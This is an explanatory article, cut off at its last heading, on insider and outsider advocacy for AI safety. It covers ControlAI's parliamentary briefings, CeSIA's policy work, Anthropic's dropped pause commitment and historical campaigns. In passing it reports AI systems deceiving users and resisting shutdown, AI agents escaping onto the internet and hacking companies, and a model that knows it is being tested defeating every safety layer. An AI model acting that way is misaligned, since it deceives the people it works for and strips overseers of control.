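# Insider and Outsider Advocacy for AI Safety

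## What insider and outsider advocacy are

Insider advocacy and outsider advocacy are two ways of trying to change what governments and companies do. Insider advocates seek change through access, by advising or briefing decision-makers or taking jobs alongside them. Outsider advocates apply pressure from outside, through publicity, protest, boycotts, lawsuits or votes. Campaigners also call these the inside game and the outside game. Most political movements contain both. Since 2023 the choice between them has divided people who want companies to develop AI more safely, even though many of them agree about the danger.

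A typical piece of insider work is a private memo to a minister's adviser. The French Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, spends much of its time on documents of this kind. An example of outsider work is the march of 11 July 2026, when hundreds of people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a picture report for the local news site Mission Local, showed the marchers crossing a bridge behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race". The memo succeeds if one adviser trusts its writer enough to use it, while the march has to be noticed by enough people that the companies, or politicians, find it hard to carry on as before.

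### Catastrophic AI risk

Both kinds of advocate worry about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The argument about control starts from the fact that developers train a model on enormous quantities of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so it can acquire habits that nobody chose. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to. Researchers call making AI reliably do what people intend "alignment". If they have not solved it by the time someone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

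Small losses of control have already happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents fall far short of extinction, and people disagree about how far one can extrapolate from them. Advocates who expect the worst tend to think that small improvements in company practice will not be enough, which is one reason arguments about tactics get heated.

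### Four distinctions that people run together

When people call someone an insider, they usually mean four separate things at once: that the person has a position in an institution, works in private, gets on with the people in charge, and asks for things those people might grant.

- Position: whether the advocate works inside the institution that decides. This is a question of degree. The essay *Let's have more partial insiders* uses that phrase for people whom AI companies do not employ but who have some of the attributes of employees.
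- Visibility: whether the advocate works in private or in public. Company employees who sign an open letter are inside and public at the same time.
- Tone: whether the advocate cooperates with the target or confronts it. In August 2026 some 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before the authorities removed them, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. A voter who sends a polite email to a member of parliament is also an outsider.
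- Demand: how much the advocate asks for. A modest demand, such as transparency or incident reporting, lies close to what decision-makers already accept. A maximal demand is for the outcome that the advocate thinks the danger requires, such as a pause, a freeze or a ban.

The four tend to line up for practical reasons. An adviser who needs continued access to a minister has reason to be discreet and courteous, and to ask for things inside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. An organiser who needs a crowd has to speak publicly and make a demand short enough to fit on a banner. But the four don't have to go together. An advocate who privately persuaded the head of a frontier company to stop training larger models would have won a maximal demand through access alone.

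These distinctions matter for judging evidence. If a blockade turns people against a cause, that is evidence about confrontation, and it may not apply to a courteous public campaign. Similarly, the complaint that outsiders ask for too much is about their demands, and an outside group could address it by asking for less.

### A public campaign that works in private

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, fits neither stereotype. It had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it began approaching them in the autumn of 2024. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff. The tone was friendly. When a member of parliament offered coffee at a meeting that was already running late, García Martínez's colleague accepted, explaining afterwards that campaigners who have time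 only for their talking points look like salespeople.

The campaigners asked each lawmaker to sign a short statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Early readers in Parliament predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* The comparison discloses that it was written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

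Alongside these meetings, ControlAI runs a public campaign and organises local chapters for citizens. ControlAI (2026) counted more than 160,000 messages from constituents to British and American lawmakers, and 14 videos made with online creators. The campaign and the meetings support each other, though unequally so far. lgonza credits emails from British subscribers with only about five to ten of the signatures and the briefings with most of the rest.

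ControlAI's demands grew as its relationships did. It advised on an amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. It then drew up a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers nonetheless asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The group is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider, since one of the people leading its push, Luciana Berger, sits in the House of Lords (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

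ControlAI is an outside organisation that briefs in private, campaigns in public, keeps a cooperative tone and makes a maximal demand. But it mostly reaches backbenchers, who can sign statements and speak in Parliament but do not run departments. lgonza found about one documented ministerial meeting on AI for ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies.

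### Why early advocates kept quiet

For most of the field's history, hardly anyone tried public campaigning. People worried about AI took research jobs at AI companies, advised governments or joined think tanks, working "mostly behind the scenes", as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives the fullest contemporary account of the reasons for avoiding public campaigning, but disagrees with many of them.

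Habit and temperament were part of why the field did not try to slow AI down. It drew people who liked technical problems, and Grace admits that working out how to build a mind is a deep and interesting project. People willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI dismissed an agreement not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. Asking others to slow down also felt hostile, because it meant obstructing their work. It made people think of sabotage and terrorism rather than lobbying, so they dropped the idea, and Grace describes a "quasi-taboo" around it.

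Another fear was that if campaigners slowed AI in the United States, developers elsewhere would build the same technology first, with less care and perhaps with worse values. Criticism might similarly put less careful companies ahead within the industry, because the companies most likely to listen were those already inclined to be careful.

The remaining consideration, probably decisive for many people, was access. Few people were building advanced AI, and the safety researchers were friends with many of them. Those friendships got safety concerns heard inside the laboratories, and public agitation would have looked like a betrayal. Persuading the wider world seemed nearly hopeless when most AI professors were unconvinced.

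Grace answered that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, citing human cloning, nuclear power and medical trials, and that slowing AI could involve dull activities such as agreeing on precautions in advance. These examples are good evidence that restraint has precedents, but they are a weaker answer to the fear of a race, because a country loses far less military and economic power by forgoing cloning than by forgoing advanced AI.

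### The turn to the public from 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the belief that nobody would listen soon looked out of date. Open letters in 2023 put the danger of AI on front pages. That year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on alignment longer than almost anyone, changed course. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) explained that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that policymakers had begun to discuss extinction seriously. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) made public communication and policy change the new top priority, and MIRI (2024) summed up its objective as "Shut it down" a month later.

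Others had lost faith in the companies. Felix de Simone of the protest group PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned from the oil industry not to let a business set the terms of debate about its own dangers. Critics also feared safetywashing, in which a company uses safety work to look responsible without changing its conduct. The insiders' victories also proved easy to undo, as when President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2025, investors and technology executives on the other side launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to the industry.

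Holly Elmore, who has since led PauseAI US, made the case for outside work in 2023. Elmore argued that the field had been quiet because only inside work could succeed while AI risk lay outside the Overton window, and because that work suited people with technical training. The window had since moved, Elmore said, but the field had not adapted. In a poll that August by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 82% of American adults said the country should go slowly and deliberately with AI. Elmore concluded that the safety field was using half of the tactics open to it.

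Elmore argued that outsider advocacy would make insider advocacy stronger. The Alignment Research Center, for example, tested companies' models but depended on their goodwill for access. Companies facing a suspicious public would want such tests to clear their names, and politicians with worried constituents could stand up to industry lobbyists. Elmore took this model from earlier work in animal advocacy, where food companies agree to welfare reforms partly because they would otherwise face protests or activists filming in their barns at night. Elmore also thought that purely inside work had hidden drawbacks. Ordinary people find it odd that someone would help build a technology they call deadly, and people who depend on a company for their pay may come to share its assumptions.

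Elmore favoured demanding a global, indefinite pause on frontier models. This demand is short and hard to misread, and it puts the burden on companies to prove that their products are safe. In response to the worry that clumsy campaigners would make all advocates less welcome, Elmore said that radical vegans had, if anything, made moderate ones more welcome. Elmore took the danger of partisanship most seriously. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan, his opponents might reject it overnight. But Elmore argued that AI would become a partisan issue anyway and that a broad coalition offered the best protection.

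The argument from neglect is persuasive, since the first few people to try something in a field can often achieve a lot. The other arguments are weaker. Polls record what people say when asked, not salience, which is how much an issue matters to them when they vote or act. Transformer quotes Elmore's later explanation for small turnouts, that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". The comparison with farming may also make the strategy look more promising than it is, because a food company can change its egg supplier and carry on, whereas a pause would require a frontier AI company to stop its main work.

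### The main organisations

The groups differ widely in size and style.

- MIRI is a former technical research institute that now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
- The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.
- ControlAI briefs lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and campaigns publicly for a ban on superintelligence.
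- PauseAI, with branches including PauseAI US and PauseAI UK, organises lawful protests for a pause.
- Stop AI campaigns against the development of superintelligence.
- Stop the AI Race organises protests at the companies' offices.
- Irreplaceable, which climate activists and civil rights and union leaders founded, launched in August 2026 to turn public anger about AI into federal legislation.
- The French Center for AI Safety mostly advises officials in France and in international bodies.
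- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that recruits technical staff, some of them from the companies, to test advanced models.
- Social Change Lab studies protest movements and has examined what AI campaigners could learn from them.

People also move between insider and outsider roles. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes leaving a job as a safety scientist to run ControlAI's work in Canada single-handedly, and briefing more than 135 lawmakers there.

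### What the two camps disagree about

Elmore expected companies and ministers to give advocates more access when they faced public pressure. Many insiders expect pressure to reduce access. Both views are plausible, so only evidence from actual campaigns can decide between them.

It is unclear whether campaigners can mobilise the public. On 20 October 2026 Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development, but about two dozen people came to the rally at OpenAI, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The writer Anton Leicht doubts that a mass movement would help even if one formed.

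Insiders can point to new government institutes and clauses in laws as achievements, though later governments have weakened some of them. Outsiders can point to a change in what politicians will say publicly. By September 2026, lawmakers in both Britain and the United States had put forward bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), though neither country has passed one.

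## How insiders influence governments and AI companies

A successful insider usually gets a few words into someone else's document. The advocate first gains access to an official, helps with whatever that official is already working on, and earns enough trust to raise a harder subject. The advocate then proposes wording that the official can defend to colleagues, but often has little say in whether anyone carries it out.

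Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), described this work in a 2026 online account. Charbel had moved from technical research into policy two years earlier and at first found the private side of policy work "alien and slightly distasteful". About 70% of CeSIA's work is now invisible to outsiders, mostly memos and letters for a single policymaker.

### Three kinds of meeting

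Charbel sorts meetings with officials by how the visitor behaves. In a "bazooka" meeting, the visitor delivers every prepared point, assuming there will be no second chance. Newcomers with technical training often do this because they think time is short. It can work in a parliament, where a campaigner who annoys one member can still approach hundreds of others. In a ministry, perhaps three or four people matter on AI, and they all know one another, so a single bad meeting can do lasting damage.

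The "useful assistant" first finds out what the official is puzzling over that month, then sends a short note about it, even if the topic has little to do with catastrophic risk. Officials often most welcome political cover, such as evidence that a minister can safely back a measure because another official document already uses the same framing. CeSIA uses polling in the same way. Its survey with the pollster OpinionWay found that French people favoured "red lines" for AI, meaning firm limits on what it may do, by nine to one, and CeSIA can show an adviser that supporters come from across the parties.

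If this goes well, the official calls weeks or months later with a question close to the visitor's real concern. By then the visitor has gone from assistant to trusted "advisor" and can speak much more frankly.

CeSIA's contribution to the Hiroshima AI Process is an example of the later steps. The G7 countries began this reporting scheme, which centers on a list of questions for AI companies to answer publicly. By Charbel's account, CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and about when a model's risks become unreasonable. These additions are a real change to the document but far from a change in companies' conduct, since a company can answer a question about whistleblowers without protecting them.

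### Why a few words might matter

Insiders accept small gains partly because most of them favour defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards together. Engineers compare these safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, since a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose testing, outside audits and incident reporting each miss a given danger one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand, so even a mediocre layer is worth adding.

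Charbel acknowledges that the calculation assumes the layers fail independently. An AI system that could plan long-term and knew it was being tested might defeat every layer in the same way, and the true figure could then be close to one in ten. Charbel thinks rules fail for more varied reasons than technical safeguards do, because one rule may fail politically and another in court. But rules also depend on technical safeguards to detect problems. Outsiders tend to believe that the layers would fail together, so they see little value in adding a clause to a reporting form.

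Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI makes a related criticism of how Charbel measures success, which is largely by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour argues that officials pick language already inside the Overton window, so frequent adoption may show that the adviser has adapted to the officials. Charbel takes this seriously, and it is hard to rule out from the documents alone.

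### Errors that nobody corrects

Tom, a commenter on Charbel's account who works in the same French circles, doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the outcomes it listed. He also argued that private work lacks the feedback that would correct mistakes. Critics notice when a public campaign makes a mistake, and its reputation suffers, but an official who gets a poor memo from an adviser may just stop replying. Because so few officials are involved, one careless organisation could make them stop listening to all the others, who wouldn't know why.

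Charbel accepted part of the criticism and edited the text to make clear that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the negotiations on its list. Outsiders can check, or will soon be able to check, the results Charbel still claims for CeSIA, such as specific Hiroshima amendments and a section of a draft on red lines at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

Tom also warned about flattery. An adviser who needs to stay welcome has a reason to avoid subjects that the official would find disturbing, and so may slow things down. Charbel had already written that insiders must at some point explain the danger plainly or risk becoming sycophants, but did not say how to recognise that point. Tom's remedy was for advisers to state openly what they believe and why, so that officials trust them for being right. This would do more to prevent flattery than to make up for the lack of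 correction, because a candid memo can still be mistaken, and only one reader is in a position to notice.

### Advisers or parliaments

Charbel would generally rather brief two or three people in the executive branch than try to win over a parliament. The case for this is strongest in France, where the president dominates and the main AI law, the AI Act, was made by the European Union. It also applies internationally, since the world has no parliament and bodies such as the G7 consist of governments. Governments also decide how strictly to enforce a law, and they alone deal with what it doesn't cover, which for the AI Act includes military uses and models that companies use only internally.

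Britain is different, as Charbel recognises, because its prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can sometimes force a government to act. Access to ministers' advisers can also be lost in an election, while support across a legislature takes longer to build but is harder for one hostile government to remove. Charbel also admits that much of CeSIA's international strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to engage through the end of 2028.

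### What ControlAI's supporters did

ControlAI has tested the parliamentary route by briefing lawmakers, 279 of them by March 2026. *Superintelligent AI*, the page where it publishes its latest figures, gives a total of more than 400 across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. The page also lists over 125 public supporters in Britain, a level already reached by May, and over 30 in Canada.

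About three staff worked on ControlAI's British campaign. About half the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign then signed, according to lgonza. ControlAI gathered names quickly by British standards. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. But ControlAI has not yet matched the result of Friends of the Earth, which got a climate bill into the government's programme 18 months after launching its Big Ask campaign in 2005, with some 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

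Some signatories went on to do more. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the briefings. In March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment on emergency shutdowns, which would also require ministers to report on what might cause an AI emergency, including superintelligence. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, publicly argued that a ban is in states' own interest because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). Stan reported that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service signed the September letter to the prime minister. Davies (2026) announced in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that another supporter, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, would open the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber on 19 November.

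Ministers have so far declined to legislate. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres and its copyright law makes training such models illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this was an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but that is different from the state forbidding the training.

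The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to develop a global code. A few weeks earlier, the lawmakers' letter had asked for a G20 push, but for a treaty rather than a code. It is unclear whether the letter influenced him, because in those same weeks there were also reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation made headlines.

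The British experience partly supports both sides. Briefing backbenchers produced debates, a bill and a group of politicians willing to speak about extinction under their own names. But the decision still rested with a few people in government, as Charbel would expect. lgonza counted nearly nine industry participants for every one from outside the industry at meetings about AI in the department responsible for it. ControlAI has also approached the government directly, briefing the prime minister's office and giving it a draft bill.

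### Safety staff inside companies

Employees who work on safety use much the same approach inside a company, except that their jobs give them access from the start. They try to influence what the company studies, what it promises in writing and what it releases.

Research comes first, because staff can't warn about a problem that nobody has looked for. Safety teams need people, computing power and access to unreleased models, and they compete for all of these with teams whose work brings in money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never supplied close to that amount.

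A written policy lets safety staff settle which protections a model needs before anyone knows which product those protections will delay. A researcher who objects in the last weeks before a launch is delaying colleagues' work and the company's revenue. If the company has already agreed that a model with a certain dangerous ability needs certain protections, the researcher only needs a test result showing that the model has that ability.

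When a model is ready, staff test it and executives decide whether to sell it widely, restrict it or hold it back. Ahmed recounts that Anthropic described its cybersecurity product Mythos as too dangerous for general use. Outsiders can seldom tell how much safety staff influenced such a decision. Written commitments are easier to judge because anyone can compare the different versions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

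Anthropic adopted its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each with the safety and security measures needed to keep the risk acceptable (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It also committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever their abilities outran its safety procedures, according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

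The company revised the policy in October 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, without the commitment to pause. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the familiar fear of a race, in this case that one company would stop while its rivals carried on.

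Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies mainly on disclosure. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Critics call this kind of history safetywashing. To prove the charge, they need to show that the policy improved the company's reputation without changing its behavior.

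In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made commitments it could not later abandon. Another replied that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had explicitly told them so more than a dozen times and had invited them to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

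Anthropic announced the change to its policy openly, and restricting Mythos presumably cost it sales, though a sceptic can answer that calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. On this evidence, "safetywashing" is too strong a word for the policy as a whole, since the policy seems to have shaped some of what the company did. The word fits the promise to pause better. That promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing it. Safety staff can win a strong clause and still see executives remove it later without asking anyone outside the company.

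### The 2023 executive order and its repeal

Governments can reverse themselves almost as easily when they act without a legislature. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was probably the largest early victory for insiders in the United States. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. In December 2023, Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with AI grants from the safety-minded funder Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the order. The government also set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced AI.

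President Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety".

The administration later returned to testing in a different form. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described as a sharp change of course. The order directs security agencies to design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It asks developers of any model that crosses the threshold to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners.

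Company insiders also lobbied over the number of days. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Compared with Biden's order, this one gives officials an early look at the models, but it is voluntary and concerns hacking, so it does not address most of the argument about losing control of AI. Outsiders also cannot easily check how it works. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard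 and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Some of the pressure came from the industry. Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among those urging governments to take the risks seriously. *From Turing to Tomorrow* explains that the government chose to monitor frontier AI but not to regulate its development. When Labour won power in 2024, it promised to introduce regulation.

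In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. Some people took the new name as a retreat. It was one for campaigners against bias, but people worried about catastrophic AI risk lost much less, because Kyle still accepted in the letter that harm may come "from the models themselves" and instructed the institute to test models from any source.

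Narayan told Computer Weekly that the institute now examines leading systems with their developers, looking for weaknesses that the companies can fix before wide release. It has technical staff and a place inside government, which is more than most insider projects get, but it has no legal power over the companies. In 2025 ControlAI asked the government to turn the institute into an independent regulator and noted that ministers had already promised to put it on a statutory footing. By October 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill to do so.

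## What past movements show about combining pressure and access

Advocates on both sides cite past movements for support, including the British campaign against slavery, the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, AIDS activism and the climate movement. All four had both insiders and outsiders. Historians still disagree about how much the pressure achieved.

### British abolition, 1787 to 1833

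Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Transformer that the abolitionists changed the British public's mind very quickly, although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. Changing the law took longer. A small group, most of them Quakers, founded the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 but did not pass an act to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

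The committee's insider was William Wilberforce, an MP and a friend of the prime minister. Outside Parliament, Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, toured the country promoting his autobiography. Wilberforce used Clarkson's evidence in his speeches, and petitions gave him a reason to keep raising the subject. In 1792 campaigners sent the Commons 519 petitions with nearly 400,000 signatures. The Commons voted to end the slave trade by 1796, but the Lords let the measure lapse. Britain then went to war with revolutionary France, reform began to look disloyal, and the public campaign went quiet for about a decade.

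Clever drafting did more than public pressure to bring about the breakthrough against the British slave trade. In 1806 James Stephen, a maritime lawyer and Wilberforce's brother-in-law, helped design a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Ministers presented it as a war measure, and the historian Roger Anstey argued in the 1970s that the abolitionists deliberately kept their humanitarian aims out of the debate. The act ended perhaps two-thirds of the British trade, and a sympathetic government banned the rest a year later.

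Outside pressure mattered more in 1833. More than a million people had signed petitions, enslaved people in Jamaica had revolted at the end of 1831, and the planters had lost many of their allies in the Commons through electoral reform. Even so, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million and made most of the people it freed work for their former owners without pay until 1838. Historians also disagree about the role of economics. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were declining. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade, which would mean the campaigners deserve more of the credit.

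### The nuclear freeze campaign

The organisers of the October 2026 AI walkout chose the nuclear freeze movement as their model. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982 and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed the nuclear freeze at the end of 1979. Peace groups were then asking the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if the Soviet Union had to stop too, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the general public, and to enter elections last. But local enthusiasts put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns.

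Officials in President Reagan's new administration then frightened people by talking about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In 1982 voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and polls put support at around 72%. Estimates of the crowd in New York range from 750,000 to a million.

The White House took the movement seriously as a political threat. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes a presidential aide who argued that the administration could co-opt the movement only by adopting its language. Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) describes how other officials hoped to divide Catholic bishops from secular activists by talking about abortion.

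Sympathetic politicians caused trouble as well. They introduced freeze resolutions in Congress before the organisers were ready, then weakened the wording to gain votes. The House passed a non-binding version in May 1983, but *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) says it did nothing to restrain the buildup. A similar resolution failed in the Senate. Reagan beat Walter Mondale, a pro-freeze Democrat, in 1984, and the superpowers never agreed to a freeze.

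### Testing the claim about the 1982 march

The Reagan administration made some of its concessions before the march. In autumn 1981 some 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn and 250,000 in London, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Dreams for a Decade*. That November Reagan offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. According to History News Network, a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the offer, expected Moscow to refuse and wanted the propaganda victory. By April 1982 Reagan was also saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

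Relations got worse after the march. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in November, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on them. In January 1984 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1984) moved its Doomsday Clock from four minutes before midnight to three, citing an "almost complete breakdown of communication between the superpowers". The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1985, according to a chart in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

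The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came in December 1987, five and a half years after the march. *Irreplaceable* is therefore wrong about the sequence, at least if "stepped back" refers to something that happened in the two years after the march. The movement could still have contributed to the later agreements.

### What historians credit to the freeze

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who had joined the nuclear freeze movement as a student, credits it with a real but limited effect. Reagan's officials wanted to delay arms talks until they had modernised the American arsenal. According to Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), pressure from the movement led them to start talks sooner, but protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began.

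Wittner gives the movement much more credit. By autumn 1983 Reagan was telling his secretary of state that if arms control stayed an issue, he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner also calls Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in March 1985, a "movement convert" who joined activists in limiting Reagan's options. Peterson objects that the campaign had lost its force before the 1984 election and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Peterson adds that former members wrote much of the movement's history, while historians of Reagan have tended to play the movement down.

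There are several rival explanations:

- A war scare. In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians dispute how much. Reagan grew concerned that Soviet fears of an American strike might be genuine, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018).
- Election-year politics. Reagan began seeking better relations fifteen months before Gorbachev took office, as Fischer (1997), in *The Reagan Reversal*, points out. Shifting public opinion before the 1984 election is one of the explanations Fischer considers, and it would leave the freeze some indirect credit.
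- American strength. George Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. Gorbachev and his advisers denied that American military power had overawed them, according to Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*.
- American self-interest. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the arms reduction talks supported American military primacy, which would have given Washington its own reasons to negotiate.

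Credit for even a single decision can be hard to divide. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate over medium-range missiles separately from Star Wars, which made the 1987 treaty possible. According to the historian Stephanie Freeman, he later said that conversations with activists at a Moscow forum that month had shaped this choice (Johnson, 2024, *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman*). But Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended the same thing in a memo that month, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov was arguing for it publicly, according to von Hippel (2013). Congress had also restricted Star Wars to research and development, which made it look less threatening.

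The freeze movement probably deserves credit for bringing talks forward and for making Reagan sound more peaceful. The case that it produced the 1987 treaty is much weaker. The European protesters have a stronger claim to have shaped the treaty's content, because it removed the missiles on both sides, which they had demanded on their banners and Perle had not expected.

### The scientists' private diplomacy

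While the freeze campaign was losing momentum, a few American scientists gained access to the Soviet government through Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. The Americans were outsiders in Washington. Frank von Hippel chaired the Federation of American Scientists, and Thomas Cochran worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's officials refused, partly because they said nobody could verify a halt. Velikhov suggested that a private organisation do the checking. In July 1986, two months after a workshop in Moscow, Cochran's group had seismometers running near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Many members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, disliked the project, but when Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether it should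 go ahead, Velikhov told him the Americans had already arrived.

The House voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest American nuclear tests if the Soviet Union also refrained. Winning over the Senate took six more years. Freeze activists pressed for the same result by asking Congress to cut off money for testing. President Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since.

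This is the best nuclear example of access and pressure working together. The scientists weakened the objection about verification, while activists lobbied for votes. They achieved one part of Forsberg's proposal twelve years after she published it, but she had also wanted to stop production and deployment. Most of the details come from participants. The project also depended on a reformer being in power in Moscow.

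### AIDS activists who joined the committees

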